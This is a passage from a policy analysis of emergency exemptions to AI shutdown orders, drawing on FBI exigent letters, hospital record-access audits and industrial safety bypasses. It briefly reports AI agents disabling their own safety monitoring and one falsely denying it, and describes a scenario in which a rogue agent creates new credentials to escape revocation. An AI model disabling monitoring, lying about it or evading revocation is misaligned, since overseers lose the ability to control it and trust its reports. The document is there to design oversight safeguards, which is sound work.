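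The FBI later reviewed the 2,222 numbers in the letters to decide which records to keep. It first kept every number for which it found legal papers or a relevant open investigation, and tested only the rest for an emergency. By the Office of the Inspector General's figures, 461 numbers with records on file reached that test, and 57 (about 12%) passed. Those 57 are 3% of all the numbers reviewed, but that share is misleading because it counts numbers that were never tested for an emergency. Even 12% is a poor estimate of how often the letters involved a real emergency, because the numbers most likely to involve one had probably already been kept on other grounds, and the poor records made an emergency hard to prove.

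In most cases nobody had sought the promised subpoenas. Staff who signed the letters said they had inherited the practice, thought lawyers had approved the wording, or considered the follow-up someone else's job. In 2006 the FBI tried to make up for the missing subpoenas by issuing 11 "blanket" national security letters, which are orders for records that senior FBI officials can issue without a judge. All 11 were improper, and the law does not allow such orders to be issued retroactively. By then the FBI had held some of the records for more than three years.

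An identity check would not have helped, because the phone companies' employees sat in the same office as the FBI staff and knew them personally. That closeness made matters worse. One employee put an icon on his desktop so he could produce the letters himself for the FBI to sign. Another said he had not asked about the emergencies because "it wasn't my place to police the police". An AI vendor whose engineers work inside a hospital could easily fall into the same habit, and it would also earn money from every exemption it allowed.

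In October 2006, an employee at one company began stamping each letter with the legal definition of an emergency, a danger of death or serious injury, and releasing records only if the requester signed the statement. This removes the excuse of having misunderstood "emergency", though a requester can still lie.

The FBI stopped using exigent letters in March 2007. After that, emergency requests needed approval from a more senior official and a written record of the emergency, and the phone companies' staff had moved out of FBI offices by January 2008. The FBI also deleted the records of 17% of the 4,379 numbers in the exigent letters and blanket orders. But under the FBI's new guidance, a phone company could still believe there was an emergency solely because the FBI said so, so the reform added no evidence from outside the FBI.

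### When an AI agent reports the emergency

Regulators should want reports from software agents, which will often notice a failing service before any person does, but approving an exemption at an agent's request calls for more caution. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent responsible for keeping a hospital's systems running could likewise treat an exemption as part of its job. Its credentials might be genuine and it might not intend to deceive, which makes this case closer to the exigent letters than to the forged police requests.

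An agent may therefore report an emergency but not approve an exemption. Several details follow from this rule:

- The report carries a label showing that an agent wrote it, and names the person responsible for that agent.
- That person looks at the original readings, such as the length of the queue for scans, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.
- Agreement between several agents counts as one opinion if they run on the same model.
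- An agent's report does not start any deadline. Otherwise an agent could report when nobody was awake and gain access after 30 minutes of silence under the model clause.

The rule causes delay, since someone has to wake up and read the report. For a few functions, such as keeping a power grid balanced from second to second, even a phone call takes too long. The regulator can approve a trigger for these in advance, such as a set drop in the grid's frequency, which a simple meter can detect. The people who chose the threshold have then already made the decision, so no agent has to judge anything.

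### Four checks and the delay each adds

The delays in this table are assumptions, which a regulator would replace with times measured in drills.

| Check | Added delay | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | 2 minutes to sign in | A stranger with a free email account | A hacker in a genuine account |
| Call-back to a known number | 5 minutes | A hacker in a genuine account | A genuine manager who lies |
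| Second approver | 20 minutes | One person's lie or mistake | A claim that both people accept too easily |
| Evidence from an independent source | 3 hours | A false claim by a whole organisation | A false claim that no outsider can test |

A call-back would probably have exposed the hacked account at Discord, because the real officer would have denied sending the request. Apple's guidelines at the time said only that the company "may" contact the requester's supervisor. The number has to come from the register, never from the request, and replying by email is useless if a thief is reading the mailbox. An incoming call proves little because scammers often fake the real phone numbers of official agencies, according to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which counts nearly 61,000 complaints from the public about impersonation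 scams between January 2025 and July 2026.

The duty officer should not trust a familiar voice either. Prosecutors accuse three men of using AI deepfakes to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and defraud businesses of $129 million (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). A call-back guards against impersonation because the officer chooses the number. The register should hold a second number on a different network in case the emergency brings down the first.

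A second approver helps only if they judge the request independently. Suppose an approver who reads requests properly catches nine in ten false claims. If both approvers read every request, one false claim in 100 gets through. If the second reads only half the requests and signs the rest unread, 5.5 in 100 get through. At the FBI, one supervisor who signed 61 exigent letters said that when he was busy, analysts would hand him a letter and he would sign it. The second approver should therefore work outside the team that wants the exemption and write down the fact that persuaded them.

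Independent evidence is the only one of the four that tests the claim against something the applicant doesn't control. It is sometimes very easy to get. A regulator can measure a grid's frequency at any wall socket connected to it, and a water utility can confirm that a hospital's street has flooded. An emergency inside one building is harder to verify. If a hospital says that its only night radiologist is ill, the best evidence may be a staff rota that it filed with the regulator before the order, because nobody could have written it to fit the request.

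### Fifteen minutes and twenty-four hours

The four checks take 3 hours and 27 minutes when done one after another. Only the checks that fit within a function's tolerable outage can be done before access is granted.

Suppose a shutdown order covers a model that two registered services use. An ambulance service uses it to rank emergency calls and can wait 15 minutes. A blood bank uses it to plan deliveries and can wait 24 hours, because its hospitals keep a day's reserve. Both services' fallbacks fail at the same moment.

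| Time since failure | Ambulance calls | Blood deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Duty manager has signed in | Duty manager has signed in |
| 7 minutes | Call-back succeeds and provisional access opens | Call-back succeeds, no access yet |
| 27 minutes | Second approver agrees, or access ends | Second approver agrees, or the request fails |
| 3 hours 27 minutes | Outside evidence supports the claim, or access ends | Outside evidence supports the claim and access opens |
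| Time to spare when access opens | 8 minutes | 20 hours 33 minutes |

The ambulance service has time for one more call if nobody answers the first. In exchange, the regulator accepts the risk that a manager who lies alone would have access for 20 minutes, and one who also persuades the second approver would have it for 3 hours and 20 minutes. That risk is tolerable for an account that can only put calls in order, but an account that can write attack code should stay closed until all four checks are complete. The blood bank's manager gains nothing by lying unless the outside evidence is also wrong.

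The three-hour check is the best place to save time. If the ambulance service's telephone company automatically sent the regulator the number of emergency calls, the check could take a minute. The regulator would then have outside evidence of a surge before it opened access, with seven minutes to spare.

The blood bank can wait a day, so the regulator may not need night staff to handle its requests. A request made at two in the morning could wait until the office opened at nine and still be answered by half past twelve, less than eleven hours after the failure. But a weekend closure would be too long. The order to suspend Fable 5 came early on a Friday evening, and an office that reopened at nine on Monday would have missed the one-day limit by almost 40 hours.

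Unlike forged police requests, a shutdown order affects every operator at once. If 300 ambulance services asked for exemptions together, one officer making five-minute calls would need 25 hours to check them all. Each service has 13 minutes left after signing in, enough for an officer to complete two calls, so the regulator would need 150 officers. The regulator can instead send a prompt to a device it has registered in advance, and the duty manager can confirm the prompt within seconds. The prompt should display the function and the account, so a tired manager does not approve a thief's request by reflex. Officers can then telephone only the operators whose prompts fail or whose requests look odd.

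Three more paragraphs would add these checks to the model clause:

12. Before an exempt use begins, the operator's duty manager confirms it through a number or device on the register. One confirmation covers a 72-hour period.
13. If a function can safely wait more than four hours, a second approver and evidence from outside the operator must also support the claim before the use begins. For other functions with restricted outputs, the operator supplies both within four hours of starting, or the exemption ends. All other functions need both first.
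14. An AI agent may report an emergency but may not request, approve or renew an exemption. Its report starts no deadline.

Because the twelfth paragraph requires only one confirmation, the hospital network does not have to prove its identity every evening before its night-time imaging triage begins. When applying the thirteenth paragraph, the regulator should use the maximum tolerable outage already recorded in the service inventory and ignore any shorter figure that first appears in the request.

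## Auditing each use afterwards

When a service cannot wait for every check, as with the ambulance calls, some false claims will get through. A post-hoc audit reviews, after the fact, whether each use of an exemption was justified. It can catch people who misused the exemption and discourage others from trying. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Within a day of the use ending, the operator files the log and states the fact that justified the use.
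2. Software compares the log with other records, preferably ones the operator does not control.
3. Within a week, an independent reviewer examines every use that the software could not explain, plus a random sample of the others.
4. If the reviewer has doubts, the operator answers them and a second reviewer decides.
5. The regulator warns or penalises anyone who misused the exemption, and publishes the number of cases.

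### What the log should contain

A Dutch standard requires hospitals to log enough to establish beyond dispute what happened to a patient's file. Each entry gives the event, the date and time, the patient, the user and the person on whose behalf the user acted, according to *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the decision by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the HagaZiekenhuis hospital in The Hague. The last field matters even more for AI, because software sends most of the requests and the log has to identify a person responsible for them.

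For one night of the hypothetical network's imaging triage, the log might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Function and account | Imaging triage, night account | The regulator's register |
| Start and end | 20:00 to 08:00 | The cloud provider's billing records |
| Who started it, and for whom | Duty manager, for the radiology department | The confirmation from the manager's registered device |
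| Reason | No radiologist free to read scans within 30 minutes | The staff rota, filed before the order |
| Work done | 64 scans ranked | The scanners' own records |
| Computing power | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | The provider's usage data and the cap |

The scanners belong to the hospital, so a determined cheat could alter their records too, but not the cloud provider's.

The reviewer also needs a standard of justification, and a fair one is whether a competent manager, knowing what the actual manager knew at the time, would have believed that the exemption's conditions were met. If the night radiologist called in sick at 19:30 but turned up at 21:00, using the exemption was justified only until 21:00. The operator should have to prove facts that only it could have recorded. Otherwise, a hospital with bad records would be safer from an adverse finding than one with good records.

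Honest users need to know the standard in advance. In July 2026, NHS England issued guidance on staff who open records unlawfully. The doctors' union asked for clarification, and Pye (2026) reports in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* that the August version added examples of lawful and unlawful access. An AI regulator should publish such examples before the first emergency. Otherwise, a cautious manager may leave the sepsis alerts off for fear of the audit.

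### How many uses to review, and how soon

HagaZiekenhuis did very little auditing until the regulator intervened. In 2018 the hospital found that 197 employees had opened the file of a well-known Dutch person. It first judged that 100 of them had done so unlawfully, then revised the number to 85. From January to October that year, it checked no other file on its own initiative, though it checked six because patients or employees had asked.

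The hospital then proposed to check six random files a year. It had about 158,000 first outpatient visits in 2017, so if each was a different patient, any given file had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of being checked. The regulator found this plainly insufficient, but accepted another part of the plan, a weekly review of every file that staff had opened by breaking the glass. Reviewing every use weekly would be a good standard for AI exemptions too.

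The hospital objected that checks take too much work. Someone had to go through the log line by line and decide whether each person belonged to the patient's treatment team. The hospital roughly estimated that a full check would take 16 to 24 hours, since the first three steps took eight hours and made up a third to a half of the work. The regulator answered that a hospital cannot excuse a breach by citing a lack of resources.

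That may be right in law, but the shortage is common. A second Dutch hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, made two random checks and eight incidental ones in more than 15 months and was fined €440,000, according to Privacy Matters' *The Netherlands*. In Britain, National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) describes organisations whose software flags suspicious access but whose staff do not always have time to investigate. Many cases come to light only when a patient or colleague raises a concern. Any exemption scheme should therefore budget for reviewers from the start.

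Late reviews are also weaker. Dean (2026), in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager’s records*, reports that a hospital trust in Bristol was investigating whether at least five of its staff had opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a British teenager, since his death ten years earlier, in 2016. Some had left, so the trust had to write to former employees to ask why they had looked. After a week, a duty manager will still remember the night in question. For an exemption that may last three weeks, an early review can also stop misuse while it is still happening.

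### The chance of getting caught

Let r be the audit rate, the share of uses that somebody reviews, and s the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of misuses that the reviewer recognises on seeing them. One misuse escapes with probability 1 − rs. If each review is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one of k misuses is:

1 − (1 − rs)^k

With a sensitivity of 70%, this gives:

| Share of uses reviewed | Number of misuses | Chance of catching at least one |
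|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7% |
| 10% | 10 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 70% |
| 100% | 3 | 97% |

A 10% sample will probably catch a habitual abuser eventually, but it will usually miss someone who cheats once. The formula also overstates the chance of catching habitual abusers, because it assumes that reviews are independent, and they rarely are. A reviewer who can't recognise fine-tuning disguised as ordinary use will keep missing it. Regulators can reduce this problem by rotating reviewers and occasionally planting fake cases of misuse to measure how many they find.

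Misuse is deterred, at least for someone who weighs the odds, when:

r × s × penalty > gain

Suppose a vendor can make $100,000 by running other customers' work under a hospital's exemption. If the regulator reviews 10% of uses, the penalty has to exceed $1.43 million to deter this. If it reviews every use, $143,000 is enough. Frequent review is better than a large fine, because a small company may be unable to pay $1.43 million and a court may refuse to impose it.

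People also have to know that someone is checking. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 survey responses from staff at a large medical centre in Taiwan. Staff who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they would follow the privacy rules. This is weak evidence that both certainty and severity deter violations, since the survey measured intentions and people tend to overstate their own obedience.

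### Why the reviewer should be independent

Sensitivity depends on the reviewer's willingness to report misuse as well as on skill. If a reviewer excuses half of the misuses they would otherwise have reported, s falls from 70% to 35%. With 10% of uses reviewed, the chance of catching someone who misuses an exemption ten times falls from 52% to 30%, and the penalty needed to deter misuse doubles.

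Several parties have a reason to excuse misuse. The hospital saves the cost of a fallback, the vendor earns money from every hour of exempt use, and the duty officer who approved a false claim would prefer not to learn of the mistake. The phone company employees who handled the FBI's exigent letters had less at stake and still did not question them. The reviewer should therefore not work for the hospital, the vendor or the duty officer. A fixed levy on all registered operators could pay for the reviews, so that nobody's fee depends on the result.

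Colleagues should be able to report suspected misuse, anonymously if they wish, but an outsider should rule on it. NHS England's guidance, *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, advises that staff who work closely with a team are often best placed to spot unusual activity. They probably are, because a nurse knows which colleague has just divorced a patient and an outsider does not. This seems to count against using an outsider, but noticing misuse is a separate job from ruling on it.

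The rule should also name that outsider. The National Data Guardian found that information protection and human resources teams often had different priorities when handling a breach, which affected how organisations dealt with it.

### False alarms

Suppose operators use an exemption 200 times and 10 of those uses are abusive. A reviewer with 70% sensitivity looks at all of them and also wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones:

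- abusive uses flagged: 10 × 0.7 = 7
- honest uses flagged: 190 × 0.1 = 19

Of 26 flagged uses, only 7 (27%) are abusive. A regulator that fined every flagged operator would punish nearly three honest operators for each dishonest one, and the honest ones would hesitate to use the exemption again. A flag is therefore enough reason to open an inquiry but not to impose a penalty, as with the software that detects training.

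A second reviewer with the same error rates, working independently, would confirm about 5 of the 7 abusive uses and 2 of the 19 honest ones. About 72% of the findings would then be correct, but the combined sensitivity would drop from 70% to 49%, so the penalty would have to rise by 43% to deter as well as before. Asking the operator for evidence is a better second step, because an honest hospital can usually produce a rota or a message from the sick radiologist, which clears it without clearing operators who abused the exemption.

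### Letting software explain the ordinary uses

Most log entries have an innocent explanation elsewhere in the organisation's records. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) built software that looks for these explanations. If Dr Dave has opened Alice's record, for example, the software searches for a link between them, such as an appointment, and describes it in a sentence that Alice could read. A person reviews any access for which the software finds no link.

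They tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The software explained more than 94% of accesses on the test day. At that rate, up to 270,000 accesses a week would still be unexplained, which is far fewer than 4.5 million but too many to read.

The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because most accesses were repeats and the software counted an earlier access to the same record as an explanation. Simple links to appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first accesses. Many of the unexplained ones were by nurses, since appointments are usually in the doctor's name. Fabbri and LeFevre then added laboratory, medication and X-ray records and had the software infer from the logs who works together, which raised the figure for first accesses to about 73%. To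 check that the software was not accepting everything, they mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired users with patients at random. The software rejected most of these, but real snoopers may be harder to tell from honest users, because they look up people such as neighbours or colleagues' patients.

AI exemptions should be easier to explain than hospital records in one respect, because the register already lists the permitted functions. If 300 hospital networks each used seven 72-hour exemptions in a three-week suspension, there would be 2,100 uses to audit. At 16 to 24 hours each, the time HagaZiekenhuis needed for one file, that would occupy 320 to 480 full-time reviewers for three weeks. If software explained 94% of the uses, 20 to 30 reviewers could handle the remaining 126. (They would need some help with the random sample of explained uses, which guards against an abuser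 who has learned what the software accepts.)

More elaborate software looks for unusual behaviour instead of missing explanations. In tests by Yeng and colleagues on simulated hospital logs, at best 65.5% of alarms were correct with one approach and 99.8% with another. Misuse may be much rarer in real logs than in simulated ones, which would lower both figures. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review of work on health records, notes that early research lacked validated measures of success and that the logs contained little context.

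### Where to send the inspectors

Some uses deserve a full inspection even if they look ordinary, but inspectors have limited time. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models choosing what to inspect as a game between an auditor and someone tempted to break the rules. The auditor first chooses how likely each kind of violation is to be inspected and how heavy the punishment will be. The other player sees those odds, but not which cases the auditor will draw, and picks the most profitable violation. The paper gives an efficient method for getting as close as one likes to the auditor's best plan, taking that response into account.

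The deterrence formula gives a rough version. Suppose sensitivity is 70% and the largest penalty the law allows is $1 million:

| Account | Gain from one misuse | Share of uses to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Returns only sepsis scores | $7,000 | more than 1% |
| General-purpose model | $350,000 | more than 50% |
| Model that can attack networks | $1 million | more than 143%, which is impossible |

With 100 uses of the first kind and 20 of the second, inspecting half of them would take 60 inspections. Matching the inspection rate to the gain takes about 11 inspections and deters equally well. The regulator can publish the rates to help deterrence, but must pick individual cases at random so that nobody can predict them.

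Inspectors specialise, and one who can read a hospital rota may not understand a training run. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), by the same group, extends the method to inspectors who can each check only some kinds of violation. But the theory still has a gap where inspections sometimes give the wrong answer. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification among the problems its guarantees do not yet cover. Regulators should use these models to compare inspection plans, but they should measure actual error rates themselves.

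### What follows a finding of misuse

A quick warning can be surprisingly effective. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large American medical centre whose monitoring system had caught them opening records without permission in the first seven months of 2018. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had noticed and that such access was a privacy violation. It sent the other 225 no email, and disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

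| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single centre, and one of the researchers works for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. Jiang and colleagues call the trial non-randomised, but they also write that the employees who got the email were randomly selected. The trial measured only whether people who had been caught did it again, so it cannot show how many others a warning would have deterred.

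Of the 326 further violations, 313 involved the same patient as the first. Fabbri and LeFevre's software would have accepted these 313 as explained because the employee had opened the record before. A reviewer of AI exemptions should therefore never treat an earlier use as a justification for the next one.

The regulator can easily copy the same-night message for AI exemptions. It should send the message to the duty manager and someone senior at the operator, and ask for an explanation, since most flagged uses will be honest. This may well be enough to stop curious or careless staff, but a company making money from the misuse will continue, so the regulator needs to penalize it.

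British hospitals have recently had to decide on penalties in several notorious cases. In June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham and tried to kill three more. In early 2025 Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust began investigating whether its staff had opened the victims' records without good reason. Its *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* reports that it has dismissed 11 people and given 14 written warnings, 12 of them final. Manx Radio's *Eleven NHS staff sacked for accessing medical records of Nottingham attack victims* reports that one victim's mother puts the number of staff who accessed the records at 150. Some of those staff may have been treating the victims, and investigations continue.

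Criminal punishment is much rarer. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, received more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from the health sector between January and mid-October 2026, but has prosecuted only 16 healthcare staff in the past decade (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). These figures do not give a prosecution rate, because a report is not a proven crime. They do suggest that employees who consider the risk should worry more about losing their jobs than about being prosecuted, so enforcement is again left to the employer. The ICO has now asked more than 200 health service leaders to confirm personally that their safeguards work.

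The Dutch regulator instead fined the organisation, a hospital called HagaZiekenhuis, €460,000. This was a standard fine of €310,000, plus €75,000 for the seriousness of the breach and €75,000 for negligence. The fine also covered the hospital's failure to require a second proof of identity at log-in. The regulator threatened a further €100,000 for every two weeks that the faults continued after a deadline, up to €300,000. A court cut the €460,000 fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines.

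An AI regulator could fine operators for failing to keep or check logs, which removes the temptation to avoid creating evidence. It could also impose a penalty that grows until the operator fixes the problem, which gives the operator a reason to act quickly. Withdrawing a hospital's exemption is a worse option, because patients would lose their sepsis alerts for something a manager did. The regulator can instead bar that manager from activating exemptions, take back any profit and inspect every use for the next year.

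### Harm that an audit cannot undo

The main objection to relying on audits is that some harm is permanent, as when someone steals a model's weights.

A defender of audits can reply that deterrence works before the harm, so an audit can prevent a theft it could never reverse. This is true for a doctor with a career to lose. It fails in at least three cases that matter for AI:

- A thief with stolen credentials may never be found, so the expected penalty is close to zero.
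- The gain may exceed anything the culprit could pay, as in the last row of the inspection table.
- An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, and a penalty on the people responsible for it helps only if they can control it.

So the designer has to ask how much harm an undeterred user could do before the review. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from such a user, a check beforehand would stop 90% of them, and waiting for that check costs an honest user 0.5 units of harm on average. Checking first is better if:

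0.001 × 0.9 × harm of a misuse > 0.999 × 0.5

With these invented numbers, this holds when a misuse does more than about 555 units of harm. The 20 units assumed earlier for an ordinary false grant are far below that threshold, and the 1,000 assumed for a model that can break into power grids are above it.

| Exempt use | Worst misuse before the audit | When to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis scores or an order for reading scans | Other work, up to the computing cap | Afterwards |
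| General-purpose model | Harmful text or code that someone can copy | Before use |
| Model that controls grid equipment | A blackout or broken machinery | In advance, with a measurable trigger |
| Model that can attack networks | Break-ins at other organisations | Before use, for defenders vetted in advance |
| Moving a model's weights to a backup site | A permanent copy in the wrong hands | Before use, for a site inspected in advance |
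| Switching off the log | Misuse that nobody can ever review | Never |

A power company under attack may lose equipment while it waits for prior approval. Vetting people and systems months ahead, as the register does for functions, shortens that wait. An audit afterwards is still worthwhile because approvers make mistakes and credentials get stolen.

Four more paragraphs would add the audit to the model clause:

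15. Within 24 hours of the end of each exempt use or 72-hour period, the operator files its log and states the fact that justified the use.
16. Within seven days, a reviewer who gains nothing from the exemption and did not approve it examines every use that outside records do not explain, and a random sample of the others. The regulator may not penalise anyone until the operator has had a chance to answer and a second reviewer has decided.
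17. The regulator may fine an operator for a missing log even if nobody can prove misuse. For deliberate misuse, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the estimated chance of detection.
18. No exemption permits anyone to copy a model's weights unless the regulator has approved the copy and its destination beforehand.

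## Rehearsing the exemption and ending it

An exemption that nobody has rehearsed may not start when staff need it, and may not end afterwards. When a shutdown order arrives, the duty manager may be unable to find the emergency key, or the vendor may have an old account number on its list, and the sepsis alerts stop. When the order ends three weeks later, staff may forget to switch the exemption off. People notice within minutes if an exemption fails to start, because ward staff begin phoning, but nobody complains about one left on until somebody misuses the account, because everything still works.

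### Running a drill

NC12, the clause Sobel proposed in Britain, would require data-centre operators to hold regular emergency exercises so that they can safely receive and carry out a shutdown direction. It would also require secure communication channels with the minister. Both requirements are sensible, but the exercises rehearse only the shutdown. An operator could pass by switching off the whole building, including the machines a hospital relies on. The exercises should also test whether exempt machines stay on. Hospitals need a secure channel too, because a forged notice that an exemption had ended could stop their alerts.

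*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that AI developers write clear procedures for escalating an incident and test them in regular training exercises. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which officials ran into that problem a year later. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not set priorities, because nobody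 had assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was. Discussions like these expose gaps in who decides what, but they will not reveal an expired password, so a hospital also needs a live drill.

The hypothetical hospital network could rehearse its exemption for imaging triage at 06:30, while one radiologist is still covering several hospitals. It could treat the start of the 08:00 day shift as the end of the emergency. The results here are invented.

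| Step | What happens | What to time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The regulator issues a practice order | From the order to the duty manager's acknowledgement | 9 minutes |
| Request | The manager states why the fallback cannot cope and confirms it on a registered device | From acknowledgement to a complete request | 8 minutes |
| Grant | The vendor opens the exempt account | From the request to the first test scan ranked | 6 minutes |
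| Fallback | Day radiologists start checking scans as they arrive | From the start of the shift to the first scan checked, and how long they keep up | 25 minutes |
| Closure | The vendor closes the account | From the fallback taking over to the first test scan refused | 3 hours 40 minutes |

The exemption opened 23 minutes after the order, within the tolerable outage of 30 minutes. But the account stayed open for most of the morning, though nobody needed it. If the drill had ended once the service was running, the network would have recorded a success.

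The test scans are artificial and labeled as such. Testers should also send requests from the billing account, which has to stay blocked throughout. The first drills can use a duplicate account so real patients are not at risk. Once those work, the network can briefly switch off the real system, with extra radiologists on duty.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that an emergency procedure works. A network whose procedure fails half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four drills in a row. Regulators can learn more by pooling results across networks. If 300 networks each hold one drill and none fails, the average failure rate is probably below 1%, although a few networks could still fail much more often.

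### How industry manages a bypass

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic safety systems that shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Staff sometimes have to bypass these systems to test or replace a sensor, and the danger is that they leave the bypass in place. In 1987 an explosion at the Grangemouth refinery in Scotland killed one person and threw debris weighing several tonnes up to a kilometre. A valve had failed to close automatically because someone had disconnected its low-level trip several years earlier, according to *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, guidance from the insurance broker Marsh.

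Time matters because the danger accumulates. If a plant needs a safety system once every T years on average, the chance of needing it during a bypass that lasts t years is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

If a system is needed once every ten years on average, the chance that it will be needed while bypassed is about 0.01% for a 12-hour bypass and 39% for a five-year bypass.

IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, sets rules for bypasses. Elliott quotes the main ones in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, written on behalf of Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for Britain's offshore safety inspectors, and the Marsh guidance add practical detail.

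| Part of the procedure | Industrial practice | Equivalent for an AI exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Locks or passwords protect the bypass, and riskier ones need a more senior signature | A sealed emergency key, and more independent approval for each renewal |
| Time limit | Operators know the maximum time, which Marsh puts at one shift for planned operating bypasses and one to four weeks for unplanned ones | 72 hours, then renewal |
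| Substitute protection | The plant may keep running only if other measures reduce the risk enough, such as an operator standing by | Restricted outputs, or a person watching the account |
| Register | One master list gives the reason, deadline and names, and each new shift checks it against the control panel | A list of open exemptions, checked against the vendor's live accounts |
| Return to service | Operators have written steps to take before removing the bypass, and two people sign afterwards | A closing checklist with two signatures |

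IEC 61511 requires plants to tell operators the maximum time a bypass may last, but it only suggests that designers consider enforcing that limit automatically. An AI exemption should have the timer built in, because software can expire a credential more reliably than a tired manager can. When an unplanned bypass reaches its limit, Marsh recommends that the plant review it as a temporary change to the plant, with the safety department's approval. The licensing decision due when an AI exemption reaches 21 days serves the same purpose.

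HSE tells inspectors to worry about shutdown overrides that last longer than one shift, overrides that the control room does not know about, and unused keys left in the override panel. The AI equivalent of a forgotten key is an emergency credential that still works when no exemption is open. A vendor could search for these every night by comparing the list of working emergency credentials with the list of open exemptions.

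### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The crew had set some gas detectors to an "inhibited" mode that reported gas to a control panel but sounded no alarm, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The chief electronics technician testified that this was standard practice, to keep false alarms from waking people at night. The crew had also bypassed a system that cut electrical power when ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the company's entire fleet did the same.

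The rig's owner, Transocean, denied this. It said the rig's fire and gas alarms were in good condition and "not bypassed", and that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010). It was right about false alarms, since people learn to ignore them, but the remedy is to repair the detectors. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* recommends spare safeguards so that staff can repair one without disabling the whole function. The technician's account is plausible because, seven months earlier, auditors working for BP had found one of the rig's alarm panels showing faults and an override, which the drillers on duty had not known about.

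The bypasses did not cause the blowout, and enough detectors still worked to send several gas alarms to the bridge. Nobody there shut down the engines, because the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. The captain did not know he had the authority to disconnect the rig from the well, and asked another manager for permission.

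For anyone planning a drill, these training failures matter more than the silent detectors. The crew held fire drills at the same time on the same day every week, and drilling staff did not have to attend. The crew never practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig, and regulations did not require them to launch a liferaft during drills. When they launched one that night, they failed to release a line tying it to the rig, and the raft threw one person out when it hit the water.

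An AI drill should therefore come without warning, sometimes at night, and include the people who would be on duty in a real emergency. They should practise every step, including ending the exemption.

### Closing the exemption

Closing an exemption too early can hurt patients, so staff should first check that the fallback is working or that the normal system is back. The network and its vendor can then work through five steps:

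1. Revoke the emergency credentials.
2. Restore the blocking and monitoring that the exemption suspended.
3. Compare the computing power used with the amount granted.
4. Check whether anyone copied or trained a model.
5. Record who confirmed each step, and when.

The vendor should refuse every credential that was not on its list before the emergency, and let staff reapply for any they need. Revoking only the credentials that staff remember is not enough, because nobody has a complete list. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the rogue agent creates new credentials under its operator's verified billing account.

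A test is the only good evidence that the blocks are back in place. Someone can send a harmless request that the system should refuse, then check that the system refused and logged it.

Staff check the use of computing power by comparing three figures. Suppose the hospital's log accounts for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the cloud provider billed for 1.4 × 10²², and the cap was 1.5 × 10²². The network stayed within its cap, but 10²¹ FLOP are unexplained, enough for more than 20 fine-tuning runs of the size calculated earlier. Even an honest measurement error could hide one such run, so staff also have to check for a retrained model. They can compare the model's fingerprint with the one from before the emergency and list any new files, because someone may have saved a retrained copy as a separate file.

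Copying a large model out of the building should be easier to spot because of its size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, while three days of log entries for the network's sepsis alerts take up less than 1 gigabyte. A thief could send the model out in small pieces, so the check should cover the total amount of data sent out during the whole exemption.

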